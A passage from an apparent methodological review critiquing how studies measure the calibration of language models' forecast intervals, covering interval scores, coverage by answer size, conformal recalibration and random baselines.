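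The wording of the request also belongs in the report. When the prompt did not specify a level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68.2%.

Because the correct answers range from fractions to very large numbers, Qin and Andriushchenko compute the interval score on logarithms. This stops the largest answers from dominating the average but makes the result harder to interpret. They conclude from Claude Sonnet 4.5's high score and 68% coverage that its intervals were wide and still missed, but a high score could also come from narrow intervals that missed by a long way. With natural logarithms, a correct answer ten times the upper end of the interval adds 46 to that question's score. The paper plots interval widths, but a column of median widths next to coverage would show which explanation is right.

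Grouping by the size of the correct answer can show low coverage for high outcomes even when forecasts are ideal, because these outcomes are often ones that turned out higher than anyone could have predicted. In the first section's simulation, the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contain 90% of all outcomes but only 58% of outcomes near 3, which is about two standard deviations above the average. In *QuantSightBench*, most models had coverage above 80% for answers between 1 and 10, but below 65% for answers over 100,000. Much of this decline may still be real, since the question often makes the rough scale of the answer clear. Grouping by the model's own median estimate, which the prompt also requests, would avoid this problem.

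*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) reports coverage, relative width and likelihood for 11 models on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. The 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Sampling error could not explain a gap that large, but comparisons between models are less reliable because the models did not all answer the same questions. With a small reasoning budget, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no valid answer to 89% of the questions. Its median error on those it did answer was 6%, compared with about 25% when it answered most or all of the questions. A fair comparison would use only the questions that every model answered and report the share of refusals separately.

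Conformal recalibration brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. Hobor and colleagues write that this expanded the intervals by a factor of 2 to 5, but under their formula the new interval extends 2 to 5 times the original width on each side of the estimate, so it is 4 to 10 times as wide. They recommend at least 15 calibration cases per group. With 15 cases, even an interval set by the largest error guarantees only 93.75% coverage, and a finite interval with a 95% guarantee needs at least 19.

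Reporting a baseline also helps. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) compares randomly drawn ranges with the ranges eight models predicted for algorithms' performance. The random ranges had 36.5% coverage, and only one of the eight models did better, at 39.4%. The models' ranges were also 8 to 27 times wider than the true confidence intervals, so they were both too wide and in the wrong place. A fair comparison also requires reporting the random ranges' width next to their coverage.
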